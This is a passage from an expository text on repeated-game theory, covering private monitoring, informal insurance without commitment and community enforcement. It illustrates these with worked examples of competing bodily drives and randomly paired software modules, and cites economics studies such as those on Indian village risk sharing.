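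The plan with switching probabilities shows why. A drive that always grabs averages 2.75 against a partner that follows the plan, the same as two followers average with each other. Two drives that always grab get 1 each, but a follower paired with a drive that always grabs averages about 0.56, because it starts by yielding and is slow to switch. Always grabbing does as well as the plan against followers and better against other grabbers, so it spreads.

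Heller's setting involves a population, which two drives in one body do not form. But an engineer who trains many copies of two modules against each other and keeps the most successful copies would create something close to that setting.

Cavounidis and colleagues object that indifference holds only at an exact discount factor, δ. They call an equilibrium a Blackwell equilibrium if the same strategies are optimal for every δ above some threshold. Grim trigger under perfect monitoring is one, but the plan with switching probabilities is not, because it works only at δ = 0.9. If thirst follows that plan and hunger's δ is 0.95, hunger strictly prefers always to yield, so it never punishes thirst; at 0.85, hunger strictly prefers always to grab.

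They proved that this problem affects every cooperative plan in the prisoner's dilemma when the private signals are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know what both players did, seeing one player's signal gives us no more information about the other's. The result also requires every signal to be possible after every move. Under these conditions, the only Blackwell equilibrium is for the players to defect in every period. Some other games allow more than stage-game play. For one that resembles two birds contesting food, Cavounidis and colleagues construct such an equilibrium that works for every δ of at least 18/23.

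This objection is serious for drives because their δ includes the body's chance of survival, which changes with danger and disease. It is hard to see how switching probabilities could keep up with those changes.

Indifference also requires exact payoffs. Barton (2026), in *Purification and Perturbations of Communication and Repeated Games*, proves that belief-free equilibria with any real cooperation disappear if the players' preferences are even slightly private. If hunger gains 2.1 from a grab today instead of 2, it strictly prefers to grab, whatever it has seen, and if it gains 1.9, it strictly prefers to yield. Thirst can't adjust its switching probabilities to match because it doesn't know hunger's exact gain.

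Barton argues that players with such preferences use a piece of information only if it affects their own payoffs or tells them something about the others' strategies. This suggests two repairs:

- The signal can affect what the player wants. This could happen naturally with hunger, because low blood sugar makes food more valuable. Hunger may therefore grab after a bad signal without intending to punish anyone, although the strength of this response need not match what deterrence requires.
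- The signal can be informative about what the other player will do. This happens when the signals are correlated, or when players sometimes really do defect, as the traders did.

Barton also discusses "atonement". A drive that grabbed knows it did, even if the shared alarm doesn't show which drive was responsible. If strategies depend only on the alarm, the guilty drive must behave exactly like the innocent one. Letting the guilty drive make amends can reduce the damage from a punishment.

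Experimental evidence doesn't favour belief-free strategies either. Under these strategies, the more accurate the signals, the less a player has to punish to keep the other indifferent. With perfect signals, the switching probability of 0.171 would fall to about 0.111. But Heller reports that in a 2013 experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama, people retaliated more severely when monitoring was more accurate.

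These objections do not rule out every form of cooperation with private signals. According to Heller, it is an open question whether some other mechanism could make such cooperation stable when the signals are conditionally independent.

### Telling each other

Communication could make private signals public. If the hunger part reports that it got a bad signal, the thirst part learns that a punishment is due, and the two can start it together.

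But hunger must have an incentive to make the announcement. When Bhaskar and van Damme's traders exchange fruit twice, a trader who receives bad fruit gains nothing by complaining, because he believes the other sent good fruit and a complaint would lead to a punishment that hurts them both. So he says nothing, and communication does not help.

Communication does help when the game has no known end. In 1998 Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, proved folk theorems for games in which players publicly report their signals. A player's report doesn't change that player's own payoff, so the player has no reason to lie. Heller points out that these players are indifferent only about what they report and strictly prefer to cooperate. A group that experiments with lying therefore gains no advantage, and the equilibrium is stable in his sense.

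Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved that players who can talk can sustain any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than a stage-game equilibrium, provided that they are patient and each player's moves affect the signals in distinguishable ways. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, found conditions under which players who talk can get nearly efficient payoffs that they could not reach in silence.

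Hormones could carry such reports inside a body, because many organs can detect the same hormone. Software modules can publish their signals. If the engineer makes these reports automatic, the system doesn't need incentives for truthful reporting.

### Paying to look

A part may be able to see exactly what another did, but only by using time, energy or attention. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, studied players who decide after every round whether to give up some of their payoff to see the others' moves, and who cannot see whether anyone else looked.

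Grim trigger fails here too. If hunger is certain that thirst yielded, it learns nothing by looking, so it won't spend resources on it. Thirst can then grab unnoticed. Belief-free strategies don't help, because if grabbing is always one of hunger's best moves, hunger doesn't need to know what thirst did. Hunger will spend resources on looking only if it is unsure what thirst did and its own best move depends on the answer.

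Miyagawa and colleagues constructed strategies that meet both conditions and proved a folk theorem that holds however much a check reduces a player's payoff. The players check each other only occasionally. A check that reduces a player's payoff by 10 lowers the average by only about 0.1 per period if it happens once every 100 periods. But rarer checks delay punishment, so the players must be more patient when each check reduces their payoff by more.

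### How much information a deal needs

More patience can make up for poorer signals, but only up to a limit. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved that in any equilibrium

deviation gain ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

The deviation gain is what a player would gain per period by deviating, before any punishment. The payoff variance measures how much the player's payoff varies over the course of play. Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. To calculate it, we square the change in each signal's probability, divide by that signal's probability without the deviation, and add up the results.

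Suppose the gain is 2, the variance is 1, and a bad signal has probability 0.1 after yielding and 0.2 after grabbing.

- The bad signal contributes 0.1²/0.1 = 0.1 to detectability. The good signal, whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, contributes 0.1²/0.9 ≈ 0.011. Detectability is therefore about 0.11.
- At δ = 0.9, δ/(1 − δ) is 9, and the bound is √(9 × 0.11 × 1) ≈ 1. The gain of 2 is larger, so cooperation fails.
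- To raise the bound to 2, δ/(1 − δ) must be 36, which requires a δ of about 0.973.

With perfect monitoring, the drives needed only a δ of 1/2. If a grab raised the probability of a bad signal to 0.5 rather than to 0.2, detectability would be about 1.78 and the bound would require a δ of about 0.69.

### Where the bound comes from

The proof keeps track of how much a player's future payoff varies. The steps are simplest if the gain g, the detectability D and the payoff variance V are the same in every period:

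1. A deviation gains g in one period. To deter it, it must reduce the player's average future payoff by at least g × (1 − δ)/δ.
2. The future payoff can respond only to the signals. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), a deviation can reduce it by at most √(D × the variance that the signals create in it). Each period's signals must therefore create a variance of at least g²/D × ((1 − δ)/δ)².
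3. Players have to deliver promised rewards and punishments as actual payoffs. This can use up a variance of at most V × (1 − δ)/δ per period. If the signals kept creating more than that, the variance of promised payoffs would grow without limit, which is impossible when payoffs are bounded.
4. So g²/D × ((1 − δ)/δ)² ≤ V × (1 − δ)/δ. Rearranging gives g² ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × D × V, and taking the square root gives the bound.

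Sugaya and Wolitzky prove this bound even when a neutral mediator sees all the signals and privately advises each player. The bound therefore holds whether the signals are public or private, and players cannot escape it by telling each other what they saw.

### Why a good deal cannot be perfectly smooth

If both drives yielded in every period, each would always get 3, so the payoff variance and the bound would both be 0. Imperfect signals then could not deter any profitable deviation. A deal that relies on such signals must therefore have periods of higher and lower payoffs, even when both drives keep to it.

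The kind of punishment affects how much the drives lose in these spells. For a variance of 1, drives that only ever yield together or grab together must grab half the time, while drives that use penance must each do it in only about 8 percent of periods. The gain and the detectability in the theorem are also averages over the whole course of play, so they would change somewhat too.

Meeting the bound does not guarantee cooperation. The single shared alarm with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 supported no deal based on joint punishment at any δ, even though the bound allows cooperation when δ is above 0.973. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a near-converse for public signals that track each player's move separately. If detectability is large enough compared with 1 − δ, and no signal is too rare, the players can sustain almost all payoffs that are better for everyone than a stage-game equilibrium.

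The necessary ratio of detectability to 1 − δ can be far below a sufficient one. For a prisoner's dilemma with very frequent moves, Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate that players need a ratio of at least 2 to get 90 percent of the payoff from full cooperation, and that a ratio of about 340 is sufficient.

Frequent contact makes cooperation easier only if the parts also learn more about each other per second. The parts of one agent can interact many times a second, which brings δ close to 1. But if each period is a tenth as long, each signal may contain only about a tenth as much information. In the example with a δ of 0.9 and a detectability of 0.11, δ would rise to about 0.99 and detectability would fall to about 0.011, so the bound would still be about 1. When many parts share one signal, each learns even less about any particular part.

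## Shifting bargaining power: insurance without commitment

A farmer with a good harvest can feed a neighbour whose crop has failed, and will want the same help when their own crop fails. Both gain over the years, because a sack of grain is worth more to a hungry household than to a full one. But the farmer with the good harvest has to give first, and could keep the grain instead. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, notes that societies without financial markets shared risk through gifts, although no "gift police" made anyone give. A rich household gave because it expected to be poor again one day.

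Two drives face the same problem if their power over the body fluctuates. Suppose they divide 90 minutes in each period. In some periods the surroundings favour hunger, which can seize 60 minutes and leave 30 for thirst. In the others, thirst can do the same to hunger. Each period is equally likely to favour either drive, whatever happened before. A drive's utility is the natural logarithm of its minutes, so an extra minute is worth twice as much to a drive with 30 minutes as to one with 60. Both drives would rather have 45 minutes in every period than swing between 60 and 30, but the favoured drive would have to give up 15 minutes it could keep.

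### Where drives differ from farmers

If a village arrangement collapses, each household still has its own harvest. No drive owns the sugar in the blood, so after a breakdown a drive keeps only its ability to seize control. A closer parallel may be a model of politics by Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Faruk Gul, in which power passes between two parties at random and the party in power can divide all the available resources as it likes.

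Shared resources can also weaken a deal. In *Sharing Risk to Avoid Tragedy*, Mazur estimated a model of three Indian villages whose households cooperate over both irrigation and insurance. When villagers can regulate access to the water, the two kinds of cooperation strengthen each other. When nobody can be excluded, as with irrigation that a central authority provides, the investment in irrigation harms local cooperation. Drives such as hunger and thirst resemble the second case, because neither can be excluded from the bloodstream they share.

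The example also assumes that the drive with more minutes needs them less. If hunger can take 60 minutes only because the body is starving, there may be nothing to gain by giving some of them to thirst. Insurance helps when the more powerful drive has less need, as when the smell of food gives control to a hunger that is already nearly satisfied.

### An interval for every state

Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, worked out the best deals available to two households in this position. In each period, a randomly drawn state determines both households' incomes. Both households see the state, and one may then transfer income to the other. The size of the transfer can depend on everything that has happened so far. A household that refuses to pay goes without insurance from then on.

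After every history, each household must satisfy a participation constraint:

gain now over going alone + discounted future gain over going alone ≥ 0.

The gain now is negative for a household that has to give. Ligon and colleagues also allow for a direct penalty, such as a reprimand from the village council, which would loosen the constraint. The drives have no council to impose one, so their penalty is zero.

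The second household's marginal utility divided by the first's summarizes the terms of an efficient deal at any moment. This ratio equals the first household's Pareto weight, the relative weight that a joint decision gives to that household's utility. The two drives have logarithmic utility, so their ratio is hunger's minutes divided by thirst's. A ratio of 1 gives them 45 minutes each, and a ratio of 1.25 gives hunger 50 and thirst 40.

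If the parties could bind themselves, the ratio would never change. When they can't, each state has its own interval of ratios. At the lower end, the first party is only just willing to stay, and at the upper end the second party is. The ratio then follows a simple rule:

- If last period's ratio lies inside the current state's interval, it stays the same.
- If it lies below the interval, it rises to the lower end.
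- If it lies above the interval, it falls to the upper end.

The rule doesn't require comparing hunger's satisfaction with thirst's. If we doubled the scale of hunger's utility, the ratio and both ends of every interval would halve, and the minutes would stay the same. But each drive needs a consistent attitude to risk, and the rule doesn't justify calling an equal number of minutes fair.

### Terms that never settle

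The intervals for the two drives depend on their patience. Under one possible deal, hunger gets 50 minutes instead of 60 when the surroundings favour hunger, and 40 minutes instead of 30 when they favour thirst.

- Giving up 10 minutes now lowers hunger's utility by ln 60 − ln 50 ≈ 0.182.
- In each later period, the deal raises hunger's utility by ½(ln 50 + ln 40) − ½(ln 60 + ln 30) ≈ 0.0527 on average.
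- The future gain is therefore worth δ/(1 − δ) × 0.0527 today, which equals 0.182 when δ is about 0.776.

At that δ, hunger will give at most 10 minutes, so the lower end of the interval is 50/40 = 1.25. The upper end, where thirst gets no help, is 60/30 = 2. The interval is therefore [1.25, 2] when surroundings favour hunger and, by symmetry, [0.5, 0.8] when they favour thirst.

No ratio lies in both intervals. Once each drive has been favoured, the ratio is either 1.25 or 0.8, whatever terms they started with. From then on, it moves to 1.25 whenever the surroundings turn in hunger's favour and to 0.8 whenever they turn in thirst's. The drives partly insure each other, but the favoured one always gets more.

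They would share nothing if δ were 2/3 or below. Above that, they share more as δ rises, until they can keep an equal split at about 0.83.

### Why the better terms last

Under this rule, if hunger gets better terms because it would otherwise have left the deal, it keeps them until thirst needs better terms to stay.

To see why, suppose we add a third kind of surroundings that favours neither drive, so that either could seize 45 minutes. The three kinds are equally likely, and δ is 0.85. In the best deal, hunger keeps 47.4 minutes when surroundings favour it and gives thirst the other 12.6. Hunger then gets 47.4 minutes in every balanced period until surroundings favour thirst.

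If the drives instead went back to 45 minutes each in every balanced period, hunger would have to keep 48.6 minutes when favoured, because it would get less later. Delaying part of hunger's reward therefore lets thirst get more help when it is short of minutes. Delaying even more of the reward would be a mistake, because the division would then be more uneven in balanced periods than in the period when hunger gives.

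Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without Commitment*, had earlier found the best deal for two households when each transfer depends only on current incomes. Under that deal, the ratio returns to its starting value whenever the current interval allows. Such a deal would suit parts with poor memories, and in the example it lowers the favoured drive's gift only slightly, from 12.6 minutes to 11.4.

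A deal whose terms depend on past transfers looks rather like a loan. Thirst receives 12.6 minutes and gives back 2.4 in each balanced period. Ligon and colleagues compare this to the informal credit found in many villages, where there are no written records or collateral and lenders may delay or forgive repayment. In one of their examples, repayment even outweighs insurance, and a household with the lower income still has to give to the richer one because it received help the period before.

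The loan also ends as soon as surroundings favour thirst, which then gets 47.4 minutes however much it has paid back. When a participation constraint forces the terms to change, earlier history stops mattering, so the drives only have to remember the current ratio, not a full set of accounts.

### Terms that settle

Suppose that two other parts face two states whose intervals overlap, [0.6, 1.2] and [0.9, 1.6], and that the ratio starts at 0.7. It stays there as long as the first state lasts. The first time the second state occurs, the ratio has to rise to 0.9. Since 0.9 lies in both intervals, the ratio never moves again. If it had started at 1.4, it would have fallen to 1.2 and stayed there.

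Kocherlakota proved a general version of this contrast for two parties who divide a fixed total and face symmetric risks that are independent across periods. In this setting, a first-best deal gives each party the same amount in every period.

- If some first-best deal satisfies all the participation constraints, every efficient deal converges to a first-best deal.
- If none does, the terms keep fluctuating. In the long run, how often each set of terms occurs doesn't depend on where the parties started.

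The equal split is sustainable if any first-best deal is, so checking the equal split is enough to tell which case applies. For the two drives in their original two kinds of surroundings, the dividing line is a δ of about 0.83. At δ = 0.9, a drive will accept any constant share of at least 43.9 minutes. If hunger starts with only 40 minutes, its share rises to 43.9 the first time surroundings favour it, and the split never changes again.

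The required patience can be much higher when bad luck is rare. In an example from Ligon and colleagues, each household has a 10 percent chance of losing half its income in any period. The households end up fully insured only if δ is above 0.965, and they cannot share at all if δ is below 0.855. Kocherlakota shows that a stronger dislike of risk makes a first-best deal easier to sustain, because going alone is then worse.

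He also shows that the fluctuations disappear in the long run if only one party is free to leave. Suppose an engineer fixes the thirst module's program so that it always keeps its side of the deal, while hunger can still leave. At δ = 0.776, hunger then needs a steady 45.9 minutes to stay. Its share rises until it reaches that level, leaving thirst with 44.1, and this nearly equal split permanently replaces the swings between 50 and 40.

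### Punishing a breach without ending the deal

So far we have assumed that a breach ends all sharing. But both drives would then gain by renegotiating and sharing again, which weakens the threat. Ligon and colleagues point out that a different punishment avoids this problem. After a breach, the parties stay on the efficient frontier but move to the point that is worst for the offender.

Suppose δ is 0.776 and hunger seizes all 60 minutes. If the surroundings favour thirst next, thirst keeps all 60 of its own minutes and gives hunger none until the surroundings favour hunger again. The usual exchange then resumes at 50 and 40. This punishment is exactly as bad for hunger as going alone for ever, because hunger's gain from the resumed deal only just makes up for the 10 minutes it gives. Thirst now has the best terms any sustainable deal could offer it, so it will refuse to cancel the punishment.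 The deal is therefore weakly renegotiation-proof in Farrell and Maskin's sense.

### Paying in advance

A favoured drive is tempted to leave the deal because it already holds the minutes it is supposed to give. It would be less tempted if it had given some up before any drive knew which one the surroundings would favour.

*Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment* (Karaivanov, 2026) models such deposits between an insurance platform and a customer whose income is either high or low. The customer pays a deposit into escrow before learning their income, and loses it if they walk away. If the insurance was incomplete before, any deposit improves it, and a large enough one makes it complete. By the same calculation, a deposit of 5 minutes from each of the two drives would be enough to sustain the equal split at δ = 0.776. A drive that left would have 55 minutes instead of 60, and would then be on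 its own.

Deposits don't help if the platform can't see the customer's income. A customer with a high income can then claim to have a low one, and since the deposit is the same in both cases, it doesn't discourage the lie. When the customer can both lie and leave, Karaivanov finds that preventing the lie also removes the temptation to leave, so deposits still don't help. Drives that can hide how many minutes they could seize would have the same problem.

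Karaivanov also assumes that the platform always keeps its word. Software modules could have a scheduler that holds their deposits, although the scheduler would again be enforcing the deal, as a court would. Hunger and thirst have no third party to hold deposits, so they would have to trust each other with the minutes. Gauthier, Poitevin and Gonzalez (1997), in *Ex ante payments in self-enforcing risk-sharing contracts*, analyse advance payments between two parties with no such platform, and find that a party pays more in advance when it expects to gain less from the relationship. This makes sense, because a party with little to lose later has the strongest reason to leave.

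Savings can also work as a deposit, but only if a party that leaves forfeits them. If it can keep them, leaving becomes more attractive, and Ligon and colleagues show that being able to save may then make both parties worse off. Whether the body's fat reserves would help or harm a deal between its drives depends on which drives could use the reserves after the deal broke down.

### A test in three Indian villages

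The economist Robert Townsend had found that households in three villages in southern India shared a good deal of risk. But each household's consumption still depended on its own income, which would not happen under full insurance. Ligon and colleagues tested whether households' freedom to leave the arrangement could explain this.

They used six years of data on 106 households and treated each household as one party and the rest of its village as the other. For any discount factor, dislike of risk and penalty for leaving, they could calculate the intervals. They took the starting ratio from the household's consumption in the first year, then used actual incomes and the interval rule to predict its consumption in later years. They searched for the values of those three parameters that fitted best. The table shows the correlation between the logarithms of predicted and actual consumption for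 this model and three rivals.

| Village | No sharing | Full insurance | Transfers based on current incomes only | Interval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aurepalle** | 0.659 | 0.600 | 0.731 | 0.734 |
| **Shirapur** | 0.491 | 0.574 | 0.590 | 0.616 |
| **Kanzara** | 0.592 | 0.685 | 0.745 | 0.756 |

The interval rule did best in every village, but only slightly better than Coate and Ravallion's simpler rule. Most of the improvement came from letting households leave, and taking past terms into account added little.

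Ligon and colleagues made a second set of estimates to match changes in consumption instead of its level. When a household's share of village income changed, its share of consumption changed about 28 percent as much in Aurepalle, 12 percent in Shirapur and 13 percent in Kanzara. The model predicted about 12.5, 12.5 and 13 percent. They consider this a good match, although the prediction for Aurepalle is less than half the actual figure. The model's remaining errors were almost unrelated to income, so it accounted for most of Townsend's puzzle.

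But with these estimates, the model predicted much more inequality than the villages had, mainly because rich households consumed less than it predicted. The first set of estimates came closer on inequality but implied that consumption would hardly respond to income, and no single set of values explained both.

One possible reason is saving, which the tested model leaves out. Recorded village income was 1.2 to 2.9 times recorded consumption, and the researchers scaled it down to match.

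Bold and Broer (2015), in *Risk-Sharing in Village Economies Revisited*, found another problem with the model in data from the same survey. For a village of normal size, the model predicts that a household's consumption jumps when its income rises but only drifts down when its income falls, because only lucky households have to be persuaded to stay. In the data, consumption responded more evenly. The model fits much better if villagers insure one another in groups of two to four, the size Bold and Broer predict when several households can leave together. With only two parties, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the uneven response cannot arise. The model may therefore suit two drives better than a village.

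### Do past gains still count?

Married couples are a natural test of the claim that better terms last, since a household of two has no larger group to spread the cost over. Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues compared three possibilities in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply* (2026). If spouses can bind themselves fully when they marry, changes in wages never shift their Pareto weights. If they bargain afresh every year, only current wages matter. If they keep to their terms until one of them would rather leave, past wages also matter, because an old concession is still in force.

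Working hours give indirect evidence about Pareto weights, which can't be observed. A spouse whose weight rises should take more leisure, so a past pay rise should reduce that spouse's hours after controlling for its other effects, such as greater wealth. An increase in hours would count against all three possibilities.

Chiappori and colleagues looked for this pattern in survey data from 15 European countries for 2005 to 2019. They rejected both full commitment and yearly bargaining in 11 countries. In the other four, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia and the United Kingdom, they could not rule out full commitment because changes in wages had no significant effect on hours. They did not reject limited commitment, the third possibility, in any country except Greece, where the rejection was marginal.

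This is better evidence for lasting concessions than the village correlations, because it tests directly for the influence of the past. But it comes from people who can look for another partner, whereas hunger's only alternative to its deal with thirst is to fight over the same body. Nobody has tested in this way whether a drive's past strength gets it better terms after that strength has gone.

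## Many parts: punishment by the whole community

Hunger and thirst meet in every period, so either can punish the other straight away. In an agent with many parts, the victim of a breach may not meet the offender again for a long time. Suppose a scheduler pairs eight software modules at random in each period, and each pair plays the same game as hunger and thirst. Each module gets 3 if both yield and 1 if both grab. If only one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A module then meets any given other module once every seven periods on average.

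If the modules can recognise one another, each can hold personal grudges, always grabbing when it meets a module that has grabbed from it before and yielding to the rest. A grab gains 2 now but loses 2 only when the same pair meets again, which averages 2/7 per later period. Grudges therefore deter a grab only if δ is at least 7/8.

The alternative is community enforcement, in which parts that the offender did not harm also punish it. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that this can work even if each player knows only what happened in its own encounters.

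### How a breach spreads

Kandori's example relies on contagion, which works even if the modules cannot recognise one another:

1. Every module yields until it sees a grab in one of its own encounters.
2. When a module grabs, its victim starts grabbing from everyone it meets.
3. The victim's later partners do the same, and so do their partners.
4. Eventually every module grabs, and the original offender suffers too.

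With eight modules, if one breaches, there are two grabbers in the next period. The average number rises to 3.7, 5.9 and 7.4 in the following three periods. All eight become grabbers after about four periods on average.

*A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2014) gives formulas for the patience this requires. A module that starts grabbing gets 5 from each partner that still yields and 1 from each partner that grabs. At δ = 0.9, about 26 percent of its encounters, weighted by δ, are with partners that still yield, so it averages about 2 per period and would do better to keep the deal. At δ = 0.7, that share is 61 percent, and the module averages 3.4 by breaking the deal.

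The table shows the smallest sufficient δ for different numbers of modules. In the last column, every module sees every move, and all of them grab forever after any breach.

| Number of modules | Personal grudges | Contagion | Everyone sees every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **4** | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| **8** | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| **16** | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Contagion requires less patience than grudges because the number of grabbers roughly doubles in each of the first few periods.

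### Why would a victim pass it on?

A victim may prefer to keep cooperating rather than punish a defection. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, points out that a player who sees a defection in the first period knows that almost everyone else is still cooperating. Defecting in turn would speed up a collapse that will hurt that player too.

For a victim among the eight modules at δ = 0.9, yielding once more has a cost and a benefit:

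- It gives up 2 if its next partner yields and 1 if it meets the offender again. The average cost is 1.86.
- It may leave one fewer grabber in the following period. This slows the collapse, which is worth 1.14 today.

The victim therefore grabs, and the threat is credible. But if the payoff from a lone grab were 3.5 instead of 5, the loss from yielding would fall to 0.57 and the benefit only to 0.71. The victim would then yield, and a module that foresaw this could grab without being punished. With this payoff, contagion works only if δ is between about 0.52 and 0.80. More patient victims would yield because they put too much weight on slowing the collapse.

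Kandori avoided this problem by assuming that a module that yields to a grabber loses a great deal. Camera and Gioffré's formula implies that a loss of 12 would make eight modules willing to punish at any δ, however small the gain from grabbing. The loss that guarantees this grows linearly with the size of the community, reaching 196 for 100 modules.

### Amnesties and mistakes

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, found a less demanding solution. After each period, all players see a random signal that sometimes triggers an amnesty, and everyone then goes back to cooperating. If a collapse of cooperation may end soon anyway, a victim gains less by slowing it.

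When a lone grab yields 3.5 and δ is 0.9, an amnesty with probability 0.43 after each period makes victims willing to spread the punishment and still just deters a first grab. A collapse then continues with probability 0.57, so the modules discount later losses from it as if δ were 0.9 × 0.57 ≈ 0.52.

Ellison also showed how patient players can manage without a shared signal. They treat the repeated game as several separate games, played in rotation. With three games, each module returns to the same game every third period, so the effective discount factor is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, which is within the range where contagion works. A grab in one game doesn't affect the other two.

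Amnesties also protect the community from mistakes. Under Kandori's rule, one accidental grab ends cooperation for good. With the payoff back at 5 and δ still at 0.9, eight modules can sustain an amnesty about 14 percent of the time. Suppose each module grabs by accident once in 1,000 periods. The community then has an accident about every 125 periods, and the resulting collapse lasts about six periods on average, so the modules spend roughly 5 percent of their time in conflict. Ellison proved more generally that patient players can cooperate nearly all the time if mistakes are rare and independent.

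### Labels and record-keepers

Contagion punishes innocent parts because nobody knows who defected first. In Kandori's second result, each player carries a label that the community updates by a fixed rule, and patient players can then sustain any mutually beneficial outcome.

An offending module could carry the label "owes penance". Whichever module meets it next grabs while the offender yields, and the label then disappears. The conditions are the same as for penance between two drives, so δ must be at least 2/3 however many modules there are. The punishment doesn't have to wait for the victim to meet the offender again, and cooperation continues everywhere else.

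Someone has to keep the labels accurate. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled this job on the private judges who settled disputes between medieval merchants:

- Before dealing with a partner, a trader pays a small fee to ask the judge whether that partner owes unpaid damages.
- A trader whose partner cheats can complain, but only if he paid for this check first.
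- The judge awards damages but has no power to collect them. If the offender refuses to pay, the judge records the debt.
- Later partners who check the record refuse to cooperate with the offender.

Suppose each module pays 0.2 per period for checks. An honest module then gets 2.8 per period, while one with an unpaid debt gets 1. Cheating and refusing to pay damages gains a module 2 now but loses it 1.8 in every later period, so modules keep the deal if δ is at least 2/3.8, or about 0.53. This threshold does not depend on the number of modules. The modules need a currency for the fees and damages.

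The best-known historical example of such a system is in doubt. Milgrom and his colleagues applied their model to the Champagne fairs, but Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, conclude that public institutions enforced contracts there. If they are right, the fairs don't show that the model worked in practice, though its logic is unaffected.

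Software modules could use a shared log as their record-keeper. The log would not need the power to punish, but the modules must not be able to alter it. Pei (2025) proved in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* that players who can erase entries from their own records almost never cooperate if they live long enough.

This is because such a player can always restore its current record, so its prospects never get worse and it cooperates only if doing so improves them. Suppose a module has a δ of 0.9. Its total future payoff must lie between 10 and 50, and each act of yielding must raise that payoff by at least 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, so the module can expect to yield at most 36 times, even if it lives for 10,000 periods. Adding false entries causes a similar problem when the signals of past behaviour are noisy.

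### Parts that never cooperate

A mistake is temporary, but some parts may always grab because of a fault or a fixed program. An amnesty doesn't help, because these parts start a new collapse straight away. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that uncertainty about the number of such "bad" players can destroy cooperation in large anonymous groups, however patient the others are.

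Their argument compares a normal module with a bad one:

1. If a normal module always grabs, the community behaves as if it had one more bad module.
2. When nobody knows the number of bad modules, and each number is about as likely as the next, one more hardly changes how the community behaves on average.
3. A normal module that switched to always grabbing would therefore earn about as much as the bad modules do. In equilibrium such a switch can't pay, so bad modules can't earn much more than normal ones.
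4. But in any period, a module that grabs does better on average than one that yields. If normal modules often yielded, bad modules would earn much more than normal ones.
5. In equilibrium, normal modules must therefore grab almost all the time.

Suppose each module independently has a 10 percent chance of being bad. By Sugaya and Wolitzky's formula, normal modules can yield at most 8 percent of the time in a community of 10,000. In a community of 100, the limit is 77 percent, so the result matters much less. The formula holds whether or not the modules can see everyone's moves, as long as a module cannot treat particular partners differently.

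If the modules recognise one another, personal grudges still work, because a bad module spoils only its own encounters. But grudges need much more patience (δ) in a large community. Sugaya and Wolitzky's companion paper, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), found that even when identities are visible, cooperation is impossible if the square root of the number of players is very large compared with 1/(1 − δ). Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 can therefore allow at most a roughly hundredfold increase in community size.

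A community can also divide into smaller groups, though it then loses some gains from dealing with outsiders. Or it can impose fines. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) studies groups in which everyone benefits from voluntary contributions but some members never contribute. In large groups, even paying individual contributors cannot sustain contributions, but fining those who don't contribute can. An engineer could build such fines into the system.

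### Information per part

Even without bad parts, a large community needs more information to cooperate than a small one. Sugaya and Wolitzky, in *Repeated games with many players*, study groups in which chance disturbs each player's moves independently. Cooperation is impossible if the most information the signals can carry per period, divided by the number of players, is much smaller than the discount rate (roughly 1 − δ). As in their bound for two drives, patience can only partly make up for poor information.

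For example, a shared alarm that is either on or off carries at most one bit per period, or 0.001 bits per module if 1,000 modules share it. At δ = 0.9, the discount rate is about 0.1, a hundred times as large, so the alarm cannot support cooperation. A log with a separate entry for each module avoids this problem because its capacity grows with the number of modules.

The requirements are much stricter if the players can only reward or punish everyone together. This is a reason not to use a general stress signal to discipline many parts, even if such a signal works for two.

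### Groups that break away

So far, we have checked only whether one part would gain by breaking a deal alone. But several parts might break it together and keep cooperating among themselves. Bold, in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, calls it inconsistent to assume that a whole group can coordinate but a subgroup leaving it cannot.

In the game with random pairs, this makes little difference if everyone sees every move. A breakaway group gains 2 now from each encounter with an outsider and loses 2 from each such encounter later, so the threshold for δ is still 1/2, whatever the size of the group.

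Breakaway groups are more dangerous when parts insure one another, because the first few partners provide most of the benefit. If parts share independent risks equally and the benefit per period is the fraction of each member's variance removed, that benefit is 0.5 in a pair and 0.875 in a group of eight. With a discount factor of δ = 0.8, all later periods together count four times as much as the current one.

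- A part that leaves the group of eight alone loses 4 × 0.875 = 3.5.
- Each member of a pair that leaves together loses only 4 × (0.875 − 0.5) = 1.5.

Suppose two lucky parts must each give up something worth 2 in the current period. Neither would leave alone, but both would gain by leaving together. Their threat to leave together is credible only if they would then stay together, so the pair must never require either member to give up more than 4 × 0.5 = 2.

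Bold reports that Garance Genicot and Debraj Ray proved in 2003 that the threat of credible breakaways puts an upper limit on the size of a group that can share risk. This limit helps explain why Bold and Broer predicted insurance groups much smaller than a typical village. In a two-party deal, earlier terms stop mattering once one party needs better terms to stay. Bold found that earlier terms can still matter when members can break away as a group, because there may be several ways to keep them from leaving together. The best way departs as little as possible from the earlier terms.

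A breakaway group of drives would have to keep control of the body's resources against the other drives, so the limits on group size in villages may not apply to drives.

### Strangers in the laboratory

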